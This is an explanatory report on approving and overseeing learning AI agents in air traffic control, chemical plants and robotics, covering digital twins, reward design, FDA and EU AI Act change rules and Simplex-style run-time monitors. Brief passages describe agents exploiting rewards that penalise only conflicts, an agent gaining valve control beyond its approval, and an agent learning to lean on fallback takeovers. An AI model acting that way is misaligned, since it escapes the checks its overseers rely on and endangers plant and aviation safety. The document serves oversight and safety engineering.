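Trainees learn to give instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction followed. Suppose one aircraft is cruising at 30,000 feet and the pilot of another, at 26,000, wants to climb to 34,000. In five minutes the two aircraft will be less than 5 miles apart. Climbing at a normal 2,000 feet a minute, the second aircraft will be 1,000 feet above the first after two and a half minutes, so a controller who trusts the prediction could approve the whole climb.

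But if the pilot takes a minute to respond and a heavy load limits the climb to 1,200 feet a minute, the aircraft will only have reached 30,800 feet when their paths cross. The controller would have to notice and intervene. The safe instruction is to climb to 29,000 feet and stay there until the other aircraft has passed. If the radio then fails, the two aircraft remain 1,000 feet apart.

In most runs, neither instruction leads to a loss of separation, so a program that counts only those losses gives both the same score. Hawk's safety in August was perfect by that measure, but the examiners saw six failures in 90 minutes of control.

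The same gap affects how a machine learns. If every simulated pilot responds promptly and every aircraft climbs as expected, a reward that only subtracts points for conflicts, like the one for the simplified arrival task, gives a learner no reason to prefer the cautious climb. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier reinforcement learning project, though they consider it one of the more realistic ones. Its reward penalised only losses of separation, so the agent could, without penalty, make decisions that a real examiner would judge extremely unsafe.

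A developer could address this by adding a penalty for every instruction that isn't safe by itself, or by training in a simulator where pilots are sometimes slow and aircraft sometimes heavy. In that simulator, the risky climb would occasionally end in a conflict, which would teach the learner to avoid it.

### How closely the simulation matches real traffic

Both the exam and any such training depend on Project Bluebird's digital twin, a simulation of the airspace over England that the London Area Control Centre manages. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes how the twin was built and checked. The twin draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016.

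For the training exercises, the team tested whether the twin reproduces the college's own simulator. They took records of trainees' sessions, gave the twin's aircraft the same instructions at the same times, and compared aircraft positions in the two simulations every six seconds. Instructors had suggested that errors below 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet, half the required separation, would hardly affect which aircraft came into conflict. The average error was well below both limits in all 31 practice exercises.

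Averages can hide individual aircraft that go badly wrong, so the researchers also checked each aircraft in the exam exercises. All the aircraft were within the limits in one exercise, 97.9% in another and 92.1% in the third. The researchers examined the exceptions by hand to confirm that none had created or removed a conflict.

Matching real traffic is harder. Pepper and colleagues used radar data from a week in July 2019 to compare the twin's predictions with those of BADA, a standard model of aircraft performance. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the most common type in this airspace, these were the average errors:

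| Quantity | Digital twin | BADA |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 16.8 knots | 23.0 knots |
| Rate of descent | 566 feet a minute | 1,009 feet a minute |

The twin is clearly better, but an error of 566 feet a minute that lasted two minutes would put an aircraft more than 1,100 feet from its predicted height, which is more than the vertical separation it needs. Descents are the hardest phase of flight to predict, partly because airlines follow different procedures. No controller, human or machine, can safely rely on a single predicted path during a descent, so examiners insist on instructions that don't depend on one.

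The twin can also generate a range of plausible paths instead of a single best guess. In a test on the same aircraft type, simulated and real flights had similar distributions of time to reach the bottom of a descent, differing by about 32 seconds on average. An agent trained on such varied traffic can't just memorise exact paths.

A simulator can run a single sector at about 50 times real speed. Supporting a claim of one failure in 32,000 hours requires 95,000 hours without a failure, which would take one simulator about 79 days at that speed. Instructors couldn't watch that much traffic, so a program would have to judge without them whether each instruction was safe. The team is still developing such measures.

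The twin has only a simplified version of the lower airspace around London, where controllers handle arrivals and departures, so it isn't yet suited to testing the arrival job that Bieger and Thórisson analysed. People have to set up radio failures, cabin decompressions and other emergencies by hand. Keane and colleagues have written a structured argument listing the evidence needed to show that the twin is accurate enough for its purpose, but they say they don't yet claim to have shown this. According to NATS (2026), a platform based on the twin helped to assess applicants for controller training in autumn 2025.

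### Learned controllers so far

The published exam results cover only Hawk and Falcon, though Project Bluebird has developed five agents it considers mature, including reinforcement learners. The learned agents in the *Online Action-Stacking* experiments were still far from meeting the exam's requirements. In one set of exercises, two aircraft at the same height had to follow their routes without coming within 5 miles of each other. In another, a single aircraft had to climb or descend to its exit height. The exam requires an agent to do all of this at once, with more traffic.

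Those experiments did solve one practical problem. Reinforcement learning is easier when the agent has few actions to choose from, such as turning an aircraft slightly left or right. But such an agent might tell a pilot to turn left 10 degrees three times in a row, when a controller would say "turn left 30 degrees" once. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues gave the agent a small penalty for each command, which led it to issue commands in short bursts. A program then merged each burst into one instruction. With five actions to choose from, the agent did about as well as one trained with 37.

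In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the controller for a small aircraft touring San Francisco Bay. They gave the models the pilot's 36 real radio messages one at a time and compared the replies with the real controller's. The instructions ranged from a single line about the role to a long set of rules, and some runs also included a full transcript of another flight as an example.

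The models reliably sounded like controllers but were worse at saying what a controller needed to say. The example transcript helped, but longer rules did not. The longest set of rules gave the worst results, because the model's mistakes stayed in its context and led to more. One model had started only acknowledging messages, and it replied "Roger" when it should have ended the radar service and passed the aircraft to the next controller. When the researchers replaced its earlier replies with the real controller's, it gave the right instruction and frequency.

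This is a warning about agents that learn from their own records, because a record full of errors can make a capable model perform badly. But the test measured conversation more than control, since the aircraft flew the same route whatever the model said. Stronger models have also come out since.

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) comes closer to controlling traffic, since its models had to keep small drones apart in a simulator. It reports that a model without special training had many near-collisions and rarely finished a run without one, and that fine-tuning made near-collisions less frequent. In these experiments the developers froze the model before testing it, and none of the experiments measured whether an agent that learned a second traffic skill would keep its first.

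More people can now run such a test, because Project Bluebird's *BluebirdATC* is an open-source version of the twin that includes environments for training reinforcement learners. The project also planned an experiment for 2026 in which, according to Aerospace America, an agent would receive live data on real aircraft. Keane and colleagues call this a shadow trial, meaning the agent follows the traffic without controlling it.

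### How controllers come to trust a tool

Passing an exam wouldn't by itself make people willing to rely on an agent. In September 2026 the US aviation regulator launched an $875 million effort to use AI to make the country's airspace more efficient (Rose, 2026, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*). Ten days later, the head of the company building the software responded to public anxiety about it in Rose's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026).

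Controllers' trust in their tools depends on close experience with them. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) watched controllers at work in two UK operations rooms and held discussions of about an hour each with 12 of them. The controllers already use software that predicts conflicts, and they know it is often wrong. One said that at least half the conflicts it showed for a climbing aircraft were never real, and that the skill lay in "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another found the tool right about 90% of the time and had learned where to be careful.

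Procter and Rouncefield call this knowledge a tool's "trust contours", by analogy with a map. A good controller knows in which situations the tool is dependable. Controllers learn this from their own experience and from colleagues on the same watch, the group that shares their shifts. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that a tool doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, as long as its users can tell when to doubt it. This is a practical version of the predictability that reliability researchers try to measure, but here it comes from the users' knowledge rather than from the tool.

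The study is small, and its authors belong to Project Bluebird. The tools they observed only warn and predict, and leave every decision to the controller. An agent that recommends instructions requires more trust. One controller quoted in Stuff's *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (2026) was interested in having an agent as a second controller "if it can demonstrate to me why that's a good idea". The article suggests that the agent should always show which aircraft it has considered, and why.

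A follow-up paper, *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026), compares trust in tools with trust in colleagues. With a colleague they know well, controllers leave more unsaid and take shortcuts that save time and fuel. With someone newly qualified, they are more formal and make their intentions explicit. At first they rely on the training and testing that the newcomer has passed. Machine Basic Training could likewise give controllers a reason to start working cautiously with an agent, but any further trust would have to come from working together.

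Procter and Rouncefield describe two ways to divide the work: the agent controls the sector while a person supervises, or the person controls it while the agent makes recommendations. Supervisors may lose the skills they need to take over, and UK controllers must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to remain qualified for their sector. Rotating controllers between the two roles would help, but then the agent can't do all the work.

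Learning adds a difficulty that these studies don't cover, because their tools rarely change. Suppose a controller has found that an agent misjudges heavy jets in rain. If an update corrects this, the controller may keep overruling good advice. If the update also makes the agent worse with turboprops, the controller has no reason to suspect it until something goes wrong. If an agent changed a little every night, controllers' knowledge of it could go out of date faster than they could renew it. Adding or changing one task at a time, as Bieger and Thórisson proposed, would at least let the operator tell controllers which part of that knowledge to check again.

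## Learning agents in factories and process plants

None of the learned air traffic agents has directed a real aircraft, but learned agents do run real industrial equipment. One has controlled part of a chemical plant for more than four years, though it only sets two valves. Robots that can learn many jobs have much shorter records, and people still often have to help them. The valve controller's record is little evidence of how those robots will behave, because its engineers could build one simulator, study one set of hazards and put limits around one task. Engineers would have to repeat much of that work each time a robot took on a new task.

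### Two valves on a distillation column

ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. A distillation column separates the butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. The column's liquid level has to stay steady, and ENEOS also wants to heat the column with as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. Conventional controllers couldn't do both when rain or snow suddenly changed the temperature. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators therefore adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

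The automation company Yokogawa and JSR gave this job to a reinforcement learner. Yokogawa (2022) and Control Global describe how they introduced it:

1. Engineers built a simulator of the plant, and the controller learned there.
2. They checked what it would have done in past operating data, including periods when something went wrong, and then with live data. Experienced operators judged its instructions.
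3. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand.
4. The controller then set the valves itself, within fixed limits. The plant's alarms and interlocks, which block an operation unless certain conditions hold, stayed active. Operators could switch the controller off at any time.

In January and February 2022 the controller ran the column for 35 days (840 hours). No operator took over, and no product fell below standard. At the previous rate, an operator would have adjusted the valves 3,360 times in that period. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and over the year the outside temperature varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the column used 40% less steam than it had under manual control. In 2026 a manager at the plant said that the controller had caused no problems in over four years.

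These are the companies' own figures, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. The steam saving compares the controller with earlier manual operation, so other changes at the plant could account for part of it. Running for 35 days (840 hours) without a failure shows with 95% confidence only that the controller fails less than once in about 280 hours. Four years of continuous running without a failure, about 35,000 hours, would support a claim of less than one failure in 11,700 hours.

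But more than one version of the controller produced that record. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement says that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* says that a new, more stable version came into use in April 2022, after the shutdown. If both are right, the old version could have continued but didn't, and its successor produced most of the year's record. The plant's staff were also working on another version, which they hoped would keep the level within about 2% of its target instead of 5%. They planned to return to the current version if the new one failed. Engineers update the controller in batches, as suppliers do with language models, and decide when it changes.

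Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) describes a later, larger Yokogawa project, in which several coordinated controllers remove acid gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers also learned in a simulator, and the companies introduced them in three phases. Early results show that the plant used 10 to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less electricity. The announcement reports a "significant decrease" in manual intervention but doesn't give hours of operation or a failure rate, and the detailed evaluation was still under way.

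### The gap between the simulator and the plant

A controller that learns in a simulator also learns the simulator's mistakes. Suppose that in the simulator the liquid level rises by half a percentage point for every 1% that a valve opens. A very simple controller could learn to correct any error in one move, by closing the valve 8% when the level is 4 points too high. If the real column responds r times as strongly as the simulated one, the error after each move is

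new error = (1 − r) × old error

With r = 1, the error disappears at once. With r = 1.6, a level 4 points too high becomes 2.4 points too low, then 1.4 too high, and the error keeps shrinking. With r = 2.2, the same starting level becomes 4.8 points too low, then 5.8 too high, and the swings keep growing. The controller would have scored perfectly in the simulator in all three cases. Developers can vary r during training, which favours gentler corrections that work across a range of responses, but they have to guess how wide that range should be.

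Testing the controller on past data catches only some of these errors. If an operator once opened a valve by 2% and the controller would have opened it by 6%, the records show how the column responded to 2%, but not how it would have responded to 6%. The six months of manual review at Yokkaichi helped, because operators tried the controller's recommendations on the real column. But they entered only the ones they accepted, so the most unusual moves were probably tested least before the controller took over.

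### Robots that practise on the real task

A robot can avoid the simulator altogether if its failures are cheap. A badly folded box costs a sheet of cardboard, so the company Physical Intelligence lets its robots practise on real boxes. Their software is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how such a model learns from its own attempts:

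1. After general training on data from many tasks and robots, the model learns to copy people's demonstrations of the new task.
2. The robot attempts the task. In some attempts, an expert takes over by remote control to correct a mistake. A person records whether each attempt succeeded.
3. A second network learns to estimate, from the images, how much longer the robot will need to finish. A poor grip on a coffee filter raises the estimate straight away, even if the robot only fails later, when it tries to insert the filter.
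4. A program uses these estimates to label each action as positive or negative. The expert's corrections always count as positive.
5. The model trains on all the attempts, good and bad, with the labels as part of its input. At work, the robot's software always supplies the positive label, so the model produces the kind of action that went with progress.

Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) explains that copying demonstrations isn't enough, because a small mistake puts the robot in a position the demonstrations didn't cover, where it is likely to make a bigger one. Data from the robot's own attempts includes those positions.

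For box assembly, the robots went through two rounds of practice, each with 600 attempts on their own and 360 with an expert ready to intervene. The number of boxes per hour dropped after the first round but had doubled after the second. The final model folded and labelled about 90% of the boxes within the ten-minute limit, and most failures came from running out of time. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position in which it often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. The company also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours and used robots to assemble 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. It judged all of these results itself and gave no failure rate for the long demonstrations.

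This training is only partly cumulative. The general model can attempt many tasks, but Amin and colleagues improved a separate copy for each one, so practice on the coffee task did not improve performance on the box task. Each round of training also started again from the general model, because starting from the previous round's result could let the behaviour drift. Only the store of recorded attempts grows from round to round. This protects each skill well, but it requires repeating the training and keeping a specialist model for every task.

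Physical Intelligence later used some of its customers' robot data to train the shared model. Weave, which runs laundry-folding robots, reported in Physical Intelligence (2026) that including its data halved human interventions per load and cut repeated missed grasps by 42%. This is evidence that a working robot's records can improve a later model, but the result concerns the same task, laundry. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers, who upload their own data and receive a version adapted to their robot (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026).

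### Trials in factories and warehouses

Ultra, another customer of Physical Intelligence, uses that company's models to pack online orders in warehouses. In the longest published factory trial of a humanoid robot covered here, Figure 02 loaded sheet metal for welding at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Assembly Magazine (2025) gives the robot's hours and output, and the company's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* explains how Figure judged the trial. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) compared four robot-control models made by others, testing them at Positronic Robotics on moving objects from one bin to another.

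| Trial | Amount of work | Failures or interventions | Fallback | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra, packing orders | One full shift | 96.4% "autonomy" | Remote staff take over | Ultra |
| Figure 02, loading metal parts | 1,250 hours over 11 months | Targets only: over 99% of loads correct, no interventions in a shift | A person pauses or resets the robot | Figure |
| Two best models, moving objects between bins | 165 runs each | Safety stops in 4.2% of runs | An operator stops the robot | Positronic Robotics, in a blind test |

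If Ultra's figure is a share of working time, people were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. In theory, one remote worker could then look after 27 robots if no two needed help at once.

The BMW figures are harder to interpret. Two robots loaded more than 90,000 parts, three at a time, in about 30,000 cycles. heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* gives a target of 84 seconds per cycle. At that speed, 30,000 cycles would take 700 hours, but the robots ran for 1,250, so they either worked more slowly or spent a lot of time waiting. Even a 99% success rate would have meant about 300 bad loads. The job was also as narrow as the valve controller's, with the same parts going to the same fixture.

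Figure's robots do much worse when the surroundings change. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports the company's own test of a newer model in 30 unfamiliar homes, where the robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without the company's recordings of human behaviour. The broader training helped a lot, but 56% is still far below what a factory needs.

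Positronic's test had better safeguards against overstated results. All four models trained on the same 449 demonstrations, a program chose at random which one ran next, and the operator didn't know which it was. The objects were spoons, towels, scissors and batteries. With each failure counted as 240 seconds, the two best models took about 77 seconds per object, compared with 10.5 for a person steering the same arm by remote control. Arkhangelskiy used each model's standard training settings, so its developers could probably get better results from it, and the Physical Intelligence model tested was an open one older than π∗0.6.

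He also surveyed 13 earlier papers on such robots and found that the papers typically reported 10 to 20 trials per condition and no confidence intervals. Estimating a success rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 380 trials.

Companies are nevertheless expanding their humanoid robot programmes. BMW is testing more humanoids at Spartanburg and Leipzig (eWeek, *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI*, 2026). The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 of Apptronik's humanoids into warehouses over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026).

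### What a 99% success rate means over a shift

Suppose a robot picks up and places one item every 30 seconds and succeeds 99% of the time. It fails once in 100 cycles on average, and 100 cycles take 3,000 seconds, so it fails about once every 50 minutes. An eight-hour shift has 960 cycles. If failures are independent, these are the results at different success rates:

| Success rate | Average time between failures | Failures per shift | Chance of a shift without failure |
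|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 minutes | 96 | Practically none |
| 99% | 50 minutes | 9.6 | About 1 in 15,500 |
| 99.9% | 8 hours 20 minutes | About 1 | 38% |
| 99.99% | 83 hours | 0.1 | 91% |

The best model in Positronic's tests worked for about four minutes between human assists, according to the company's talk at *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026).

Whether 99% is good enough depends on the consequences of a failure. A warehouse with 1,000 such robots would have 1,200 failures an hour. If each took a person two minutes to fix, 40 people could keep all the robots going, and the owner might be very happy with that. With a success rate of 99.9%, four people would be enough. But if one failure in a thousand broke a machine or injured someone, the warehouse would have more than one serious accident an hour at 99%. Ultra can deploy its robots now because a badly packed order is usually a small problem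 and somebody can fix it remotely.

### Language-model agents for maintenance

Language-model agents in industry mostly work with information about the equipment. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), developed at IBM, is a test of how well agents help monitor machines and schedule maintenance. The first version had more than 140 questions written by people and based on real industrial situations. The current one has 467, in six areas of work, according to *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026).

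A maintenance engineer might ask which pumps serving a particular cooling unit have failed more than once since their last overhaul. The agent has to work out what the question requires, choose a specialised agent or tool, fetch the records, interpret them and write an answer. The work orders, sensor readings and lists of possible faults are in separate files, and there may be no single file that lists which pumps serve which unit.

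Agents fail mostly on questions that require them to count across many documents, combine several sources or follow connections between machines that the files don't state. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer* attributes much of the problem to how the data are stored. A knowledge graph would leave the agent less to infer, because it explicitly records connections such as which pump serves which unit. The benchmark deliberately uses flat files, because it measures how well an agent performs without such help. A plant that has organised its data could therefore see fewer errors from the same model.

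More than 500 agents have taken the public test, but it uses simulated sensors and records. It provides no hours of plant operation, no rate of human intervention and no evidence about what happens after a wrong answer. It also measures what an agent can do with its existing abilities and tools, so a good score wouldn't show that the agent learns from one repair to the next. The evidence it provides for reliable plant operation is at an earlier stage than the evidence for the valve controller was before its six months of review.

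### Worn parts, changed materials and rare faults

Equipment changes even when the task stays the same. At BMW, Figure 02's weak point was its compact forearm, where heat stressed the electronics. A worn sensor is harder to notice because the controller's own records can look perfect. If a level sensor drifts until it reads 4 points too low, a controller like the one at Yokkaichi will hold the liquid 4 points too high while its records show the level on target. Only a second instrument or a product test would reveal the error. Robots have a similar weakness with cameras. In Positronic's tests, moving a bin from the camera's side of the robot to the opposite side changed one model's completion rate by 22 percentage points.

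Materials vary too. Flattened boxes stick together, so Physical Intelligence's robot sometimes picks up several and has to put the extras back. Robots in Chinese garment factories have to separate thin layers of cloth. Too much force distorts the fabric and too little fails to grip it, according to People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). A robot that has learned the right force for cotton may have to learn it again for silk. The distillation column coped with daily changes in its raw material, but those were variations within one process that its operators had known for years.

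Rare faults are harder because training may contain no examples of them. Ultra describes its work as having a "long tail" of unusual items, packaging and machine behaviour. When the model gets stuck, a remote worker takes over, and the recording becomes training data for the next version. The model therefore learns about a fault only after it has happened. That is acceptable for minor faults such as a torn envelope, but engineers have to rehearse dangerous ones, such as a burst pipe, in a simulator. Simulations of dangerous faults are the least certain to be accurate, because engineers have few real cases to check them against.

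### Knowing when to step in

All these systems rely on a person as a fallback, which works only if the person can tell when to act. During the 35 days at Yokkaichi, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the controller. It was moving the valves in ways they had never thought of, and they couldn't tell a clever move from a mistake. No takeover was needed, and the staff say they have since learned new techniques by watching it. But the calls show that six months of reviewing its recommendations had not taught the operators what to expect. They had time to phone someone because they were running a column, but a person beside a fast-moving robot arm may not.

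Physical Intelligence found the same limit in training. An expert's correction is useful only if the expert notices the mistake in time and then does better than the agent, and taking over disturbs the task. Corrections work for obvious errors but not for small faults such as a slightly slow or awkward movement.

The manual fallback can also become less reliable the longer the controller works well. Staff at Yokkaichi say they can always stop the controller and return to normal operation. For these two valves, that meant a person adjusting them every 15 minutes, because the conventional system had never been able to. Yokogawa says one benefit of the controller is that experienced operators no longer have to do this around the clock. But after four years, some of the people on shift may have had little practice at it, so the plant runs the same risk of lost skills as a control room where people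 only supervise.

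## Approving a system that keeps learning after it is deployed

Engineers and authorities approve a machine by examining it in its current state and deciding that it is safe enough for a stated job. A cumulative learner will soon differ from the system they examined, and it may also be doing a different job.

Suppose a chemical plant installs a language-model agent to schedule production. The agent decides when each batch runs and when equipment stops for cleaning, and the plant's engineers approve it for that work. It can also read the plant's instruments. After some weeks it finds that the liquid level in a distillation column swings whenever the feed changes, and that opening a steam valve slightly ten minutes before the change prevents the swing. It saves this as a skill and starts using it. The plant may run better, but nobody has assessed how well the agent controls valves. A bad valve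 movement could flood the column, which is more serious than losing a day's production to a bad schedule.

The plant could freeze the agent and approve each new version, approve a plan of permitted changes beforehand, or let the agent learn freely inside limits that a simpler system enforces.

### Freezing the agent and approving each version

To freeze an agent, the supplier must fix everything that affects its behaviour, including the weights, the harness, the instructions, the stored notes and skills, and the list of tools the agent may use. The supplier submits this exact version with its test results and an analysis of what could go wrong. Examiners test it on the stated job. Once the agent is running, the operator watches its failure rate and keeps the previous version ready.

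A frozen scheduler can still discover a trick that uses the valve, but the harness stores the new skill where the working agent can't load it. The harness should also block all commands to the valve, because the approval doesn't cover them.

If the plant wants to use the skill, the supplier builds a new version for the examiners to test. Valve control is new, so it needs all the testing that the controller at Yokkaichi received, from the simulator to months of reviewed recommendations. Scheduling needs a retest because the update may have damaged it. If the supplier added only a written skill, this retest can concentrate on cases where the harness loads it. The examiners also have to test the two jobs together, because an agent that can smooth out feed changes may start scheduling more of them, which neither separate test would reveal.

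A claim of less than one failure in a thousand decisions requires 3,000 trials without a failure. An agent that moves a valve every 15 minutes needs 31 days to make that many decisions. A supplier that tested monthly releases only on the live plant would finish testing each one about when the next was due.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's non-binding 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that finish learning before approval, so an arrivals agent that rewrote its own skills during a shift would fall outside it. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on more detailed specifications.

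### Approving a plan of changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) met the same problem with medical software, such as programs that look for tumours in scans. A manufacturer would normally need a new authorisation for each significant change. With a predetermined change control plan, the FDA authorises certain changes in advance, when it reviews the device itself. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* lists the three parts of a plan:

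1. The description of modifications says which changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The modification protocol says how it will develop, test and install each one, and what results an update must achieve.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

The FDA examines the first version and the plan for updating it. The manufacturer then tests each update itself and installs it only if it passes. The FDA's guidance also explains which changes still need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

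A plan might allow the supplier to retrain the scheduling agent's estimates of batch times every month. After each update, the agent would have to schedule 200 past weeks without breaking a cleaning or storage rule, and with output no more than 1% below that of the version the engineers first approved. If the 1% limit were measured against the previous version instead, ten updates could lower output by almost 10%.

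The valve skill falls outside this plan, however well it works, so the plant would have to seek a new approval and do as much testing as it would for a frozen agent. The plant could then add valve control to the plan. The plan might let the agent move the valve by at most 2 percentage points at a time, between 40% and 60% open, and require each updated version to hold the level near its target through simulated rain, snow and feed changes. The supplier could then retrain the valve skill under that protocol without going back to the examiners.

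The weakness of such a plan is that somebody has to describe the changes before the agent has learned anything. That is feasible when the agent is getting better at a known job. But Thórisson and colleagues argued for cumulative learning because designers can't foresee everything a machine will need. A plan broad enough to permit any useful skill would give an examiner almost nothing specific to assess.

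#### The European version

The EU's AI Act has a similar arrangement for systems it classes as high-risk. These must pass a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, they need a new assessment after any "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and the conformity assessment covered them.

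CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, points out that providers can choose a broad initial assessment, which takes more work but leaves fewer changes to reassess. Learning must still stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. When a new assessment is necessary, EU guidance on product rules lets the manufacturer skip tests of aspects that the change doesn't affect. This saves more work when the system has added a note than when its weights have been retrained.

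An approved change to one system can also make another system perform worse. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital program estimates the risk of surgery, and a second program uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm about a patient. The first program's supplier recalibrates it under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate. The alarm program may now perform worse, although it hasn't changed, because its thresholds suited the old estimates. If a valve controller used the scheduling agent's forecasts of the feed, the plan for the scheduler would need to include tests of the valve controller.

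### Whether a saved note is a change

The AI Act's definition concerns a change to a system, so a change could fall under it even if the model's weights stay the same. CERRE lists changes outside the model that may alter a system's risks, including new tools, new data sources, revised instructions and adjusted safety filters. In another of its examples, a personnel department changes the scoring weights and the cut-off in a recruitment program, which may alter the risks even though the code and training data stay the same.

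By the same reasoning, a note that an agent saves and later loads is a change to the system. Whether the change is substantial depends on what the note does. A note that a pump takes 20 minutes to warm up is the kind of change a plan could cover in advance. The valve skill gives the agent a new function. A note that the high-level alarm is usually false during cleaning may be only one line long, but it could be the most dangerous of the three because it weakens a safeguard.

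People can't review every note if an agent writes hundreds. The harness could accept notes that only fill in a value within an approved range, such as a warm-up time between 5 and 60 minutes, and hold the rest for review. The operator would still need to test the whole agent from time to time, since agents have become less cautious after storing only records of harmless work.

It is also unclear who would be responsible for the valve skill. Under the Act, anyone who changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk takes on its provider's duties. But nobody at the plant decided to turn the scheduler into a valve controller. CERRE considers the rule poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

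The plant might get little help from the supplier. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, requires an original provider to give a new provider documentation and technical access. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk system. A company that sells scheduling agents has a strong reason to specify that. The plant could then have to prove that a skill no person wrote is safe, in a system the plant didn't build.

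### Limits enforced while the agent runs

Engineers can also assume that the agent might do anything and make sure that a simpler system stops it in time. Danbing Seto, Bruce Krogh, Lui Sha and colleagues described such a design, called Simplex, in 1998, as a way to upgrade control software while it was running. For the steam valve it would work like this:

1. The learning agent proposes a valve position.
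2. A short monitoring program checks whether the column is still far enough from danger for a fallback controller to rescue it, whatever the agent does next.
3. If it is, the command goes through. If not, the fallback controller takes over until the column is well inside the safe range.

Suppose the level must stay below 80%. At the worst valve position the agent can choose, it rises by 2 points a minute. The monitor checks every half minute, and the valve needs one minute to reach the fallback position, where the level stops rising. The fallback must take over at

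limit − rate × (checking time + valve time) = 80 − 2 × (0.5 + 1) = 77%

The submission consists of the limits, the evidence for the worst-case rate, the monitor, the fallback controller, and evidence that the agent can't bypass them. The monitor and fallback are simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly and sometimes verify by mathematical proof. The fallback only has to keep the level safe; it doesn't have to save steam or match the agent's skill. The operator counts how often the fallback takes over, which may reveal that the agent is getting worse before it does any harm.

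Once all this is in place, the agent can change its valve skill every day without another safety test. But limits written for a scheduler don't cover a valve. Before engineers first give the agent access to the valve, they have to set limits for the level, measure the worst-case rate and build the fallback. They also have to repeat part of this when the plant changes. If a larger valve doubled the rate to 4 points a minute, the fallback would have to take over at 74%, even if the agent hadn't changed.

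For the plant agent, each approach would require roughly these tests:

| Change | Frozen versions | Plan of changes for scheduling | Run-time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note on a pump's warm-up time | Schedules that use the pump | A range check, if the plan covers such notes | No new safety test |
| Retraining on last month's batches | All scheduling tests | The plan's tests, run by the supplier | No new safety test, but a check on output |
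| Skill for moving the steam valve | Valve control, scheduling, and both together | The same, as the plan doesn't cover it | New limits, monitor and fallback for the valve |
| Larger steam valve, with the skill already approved | Valve control | Valve control, unless a later plan covers it | Worst-case rate and takeover point |

Run-time limits only guard against hazards that the monitor measures, so the agent can still waste steam or spoil a product without crossing any of them. A level sensor that reads too low will give both the monitor and the agent the wrong level. If takeovers by the fallback don't reduce the agent's reward, it may even learn to rely on them and run close to the limit. In a plant, the fallback can often close a valve and wait, but some jobs have no simple safe state. Air traffic control is one example, because aircraft can't stop in the air while conflicts between their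 routes are resolved.

The law permits this design but does not require it. The European Commission's *Article 15* allows high-risk systems to achieve robustness through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans". It does require systems that continue to learn to have measures against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The scheduler could easily create such a loop. If the agent has a note that a pump is slow, it will rarely use that pump, and so will collect few records that could show the note is out of date.

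The international standards bodies ISO and IEC cover the design in TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI. It describes a supervising function that keeps an AI system's behaviour within safe limits, and distinguishes AI that carries out a safety function from AI that can't affect one. As a technical report, it sets no requirements. The two bodies began work on a fuller specification, TS 22440, to follow it.

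### What the law requires, and from when

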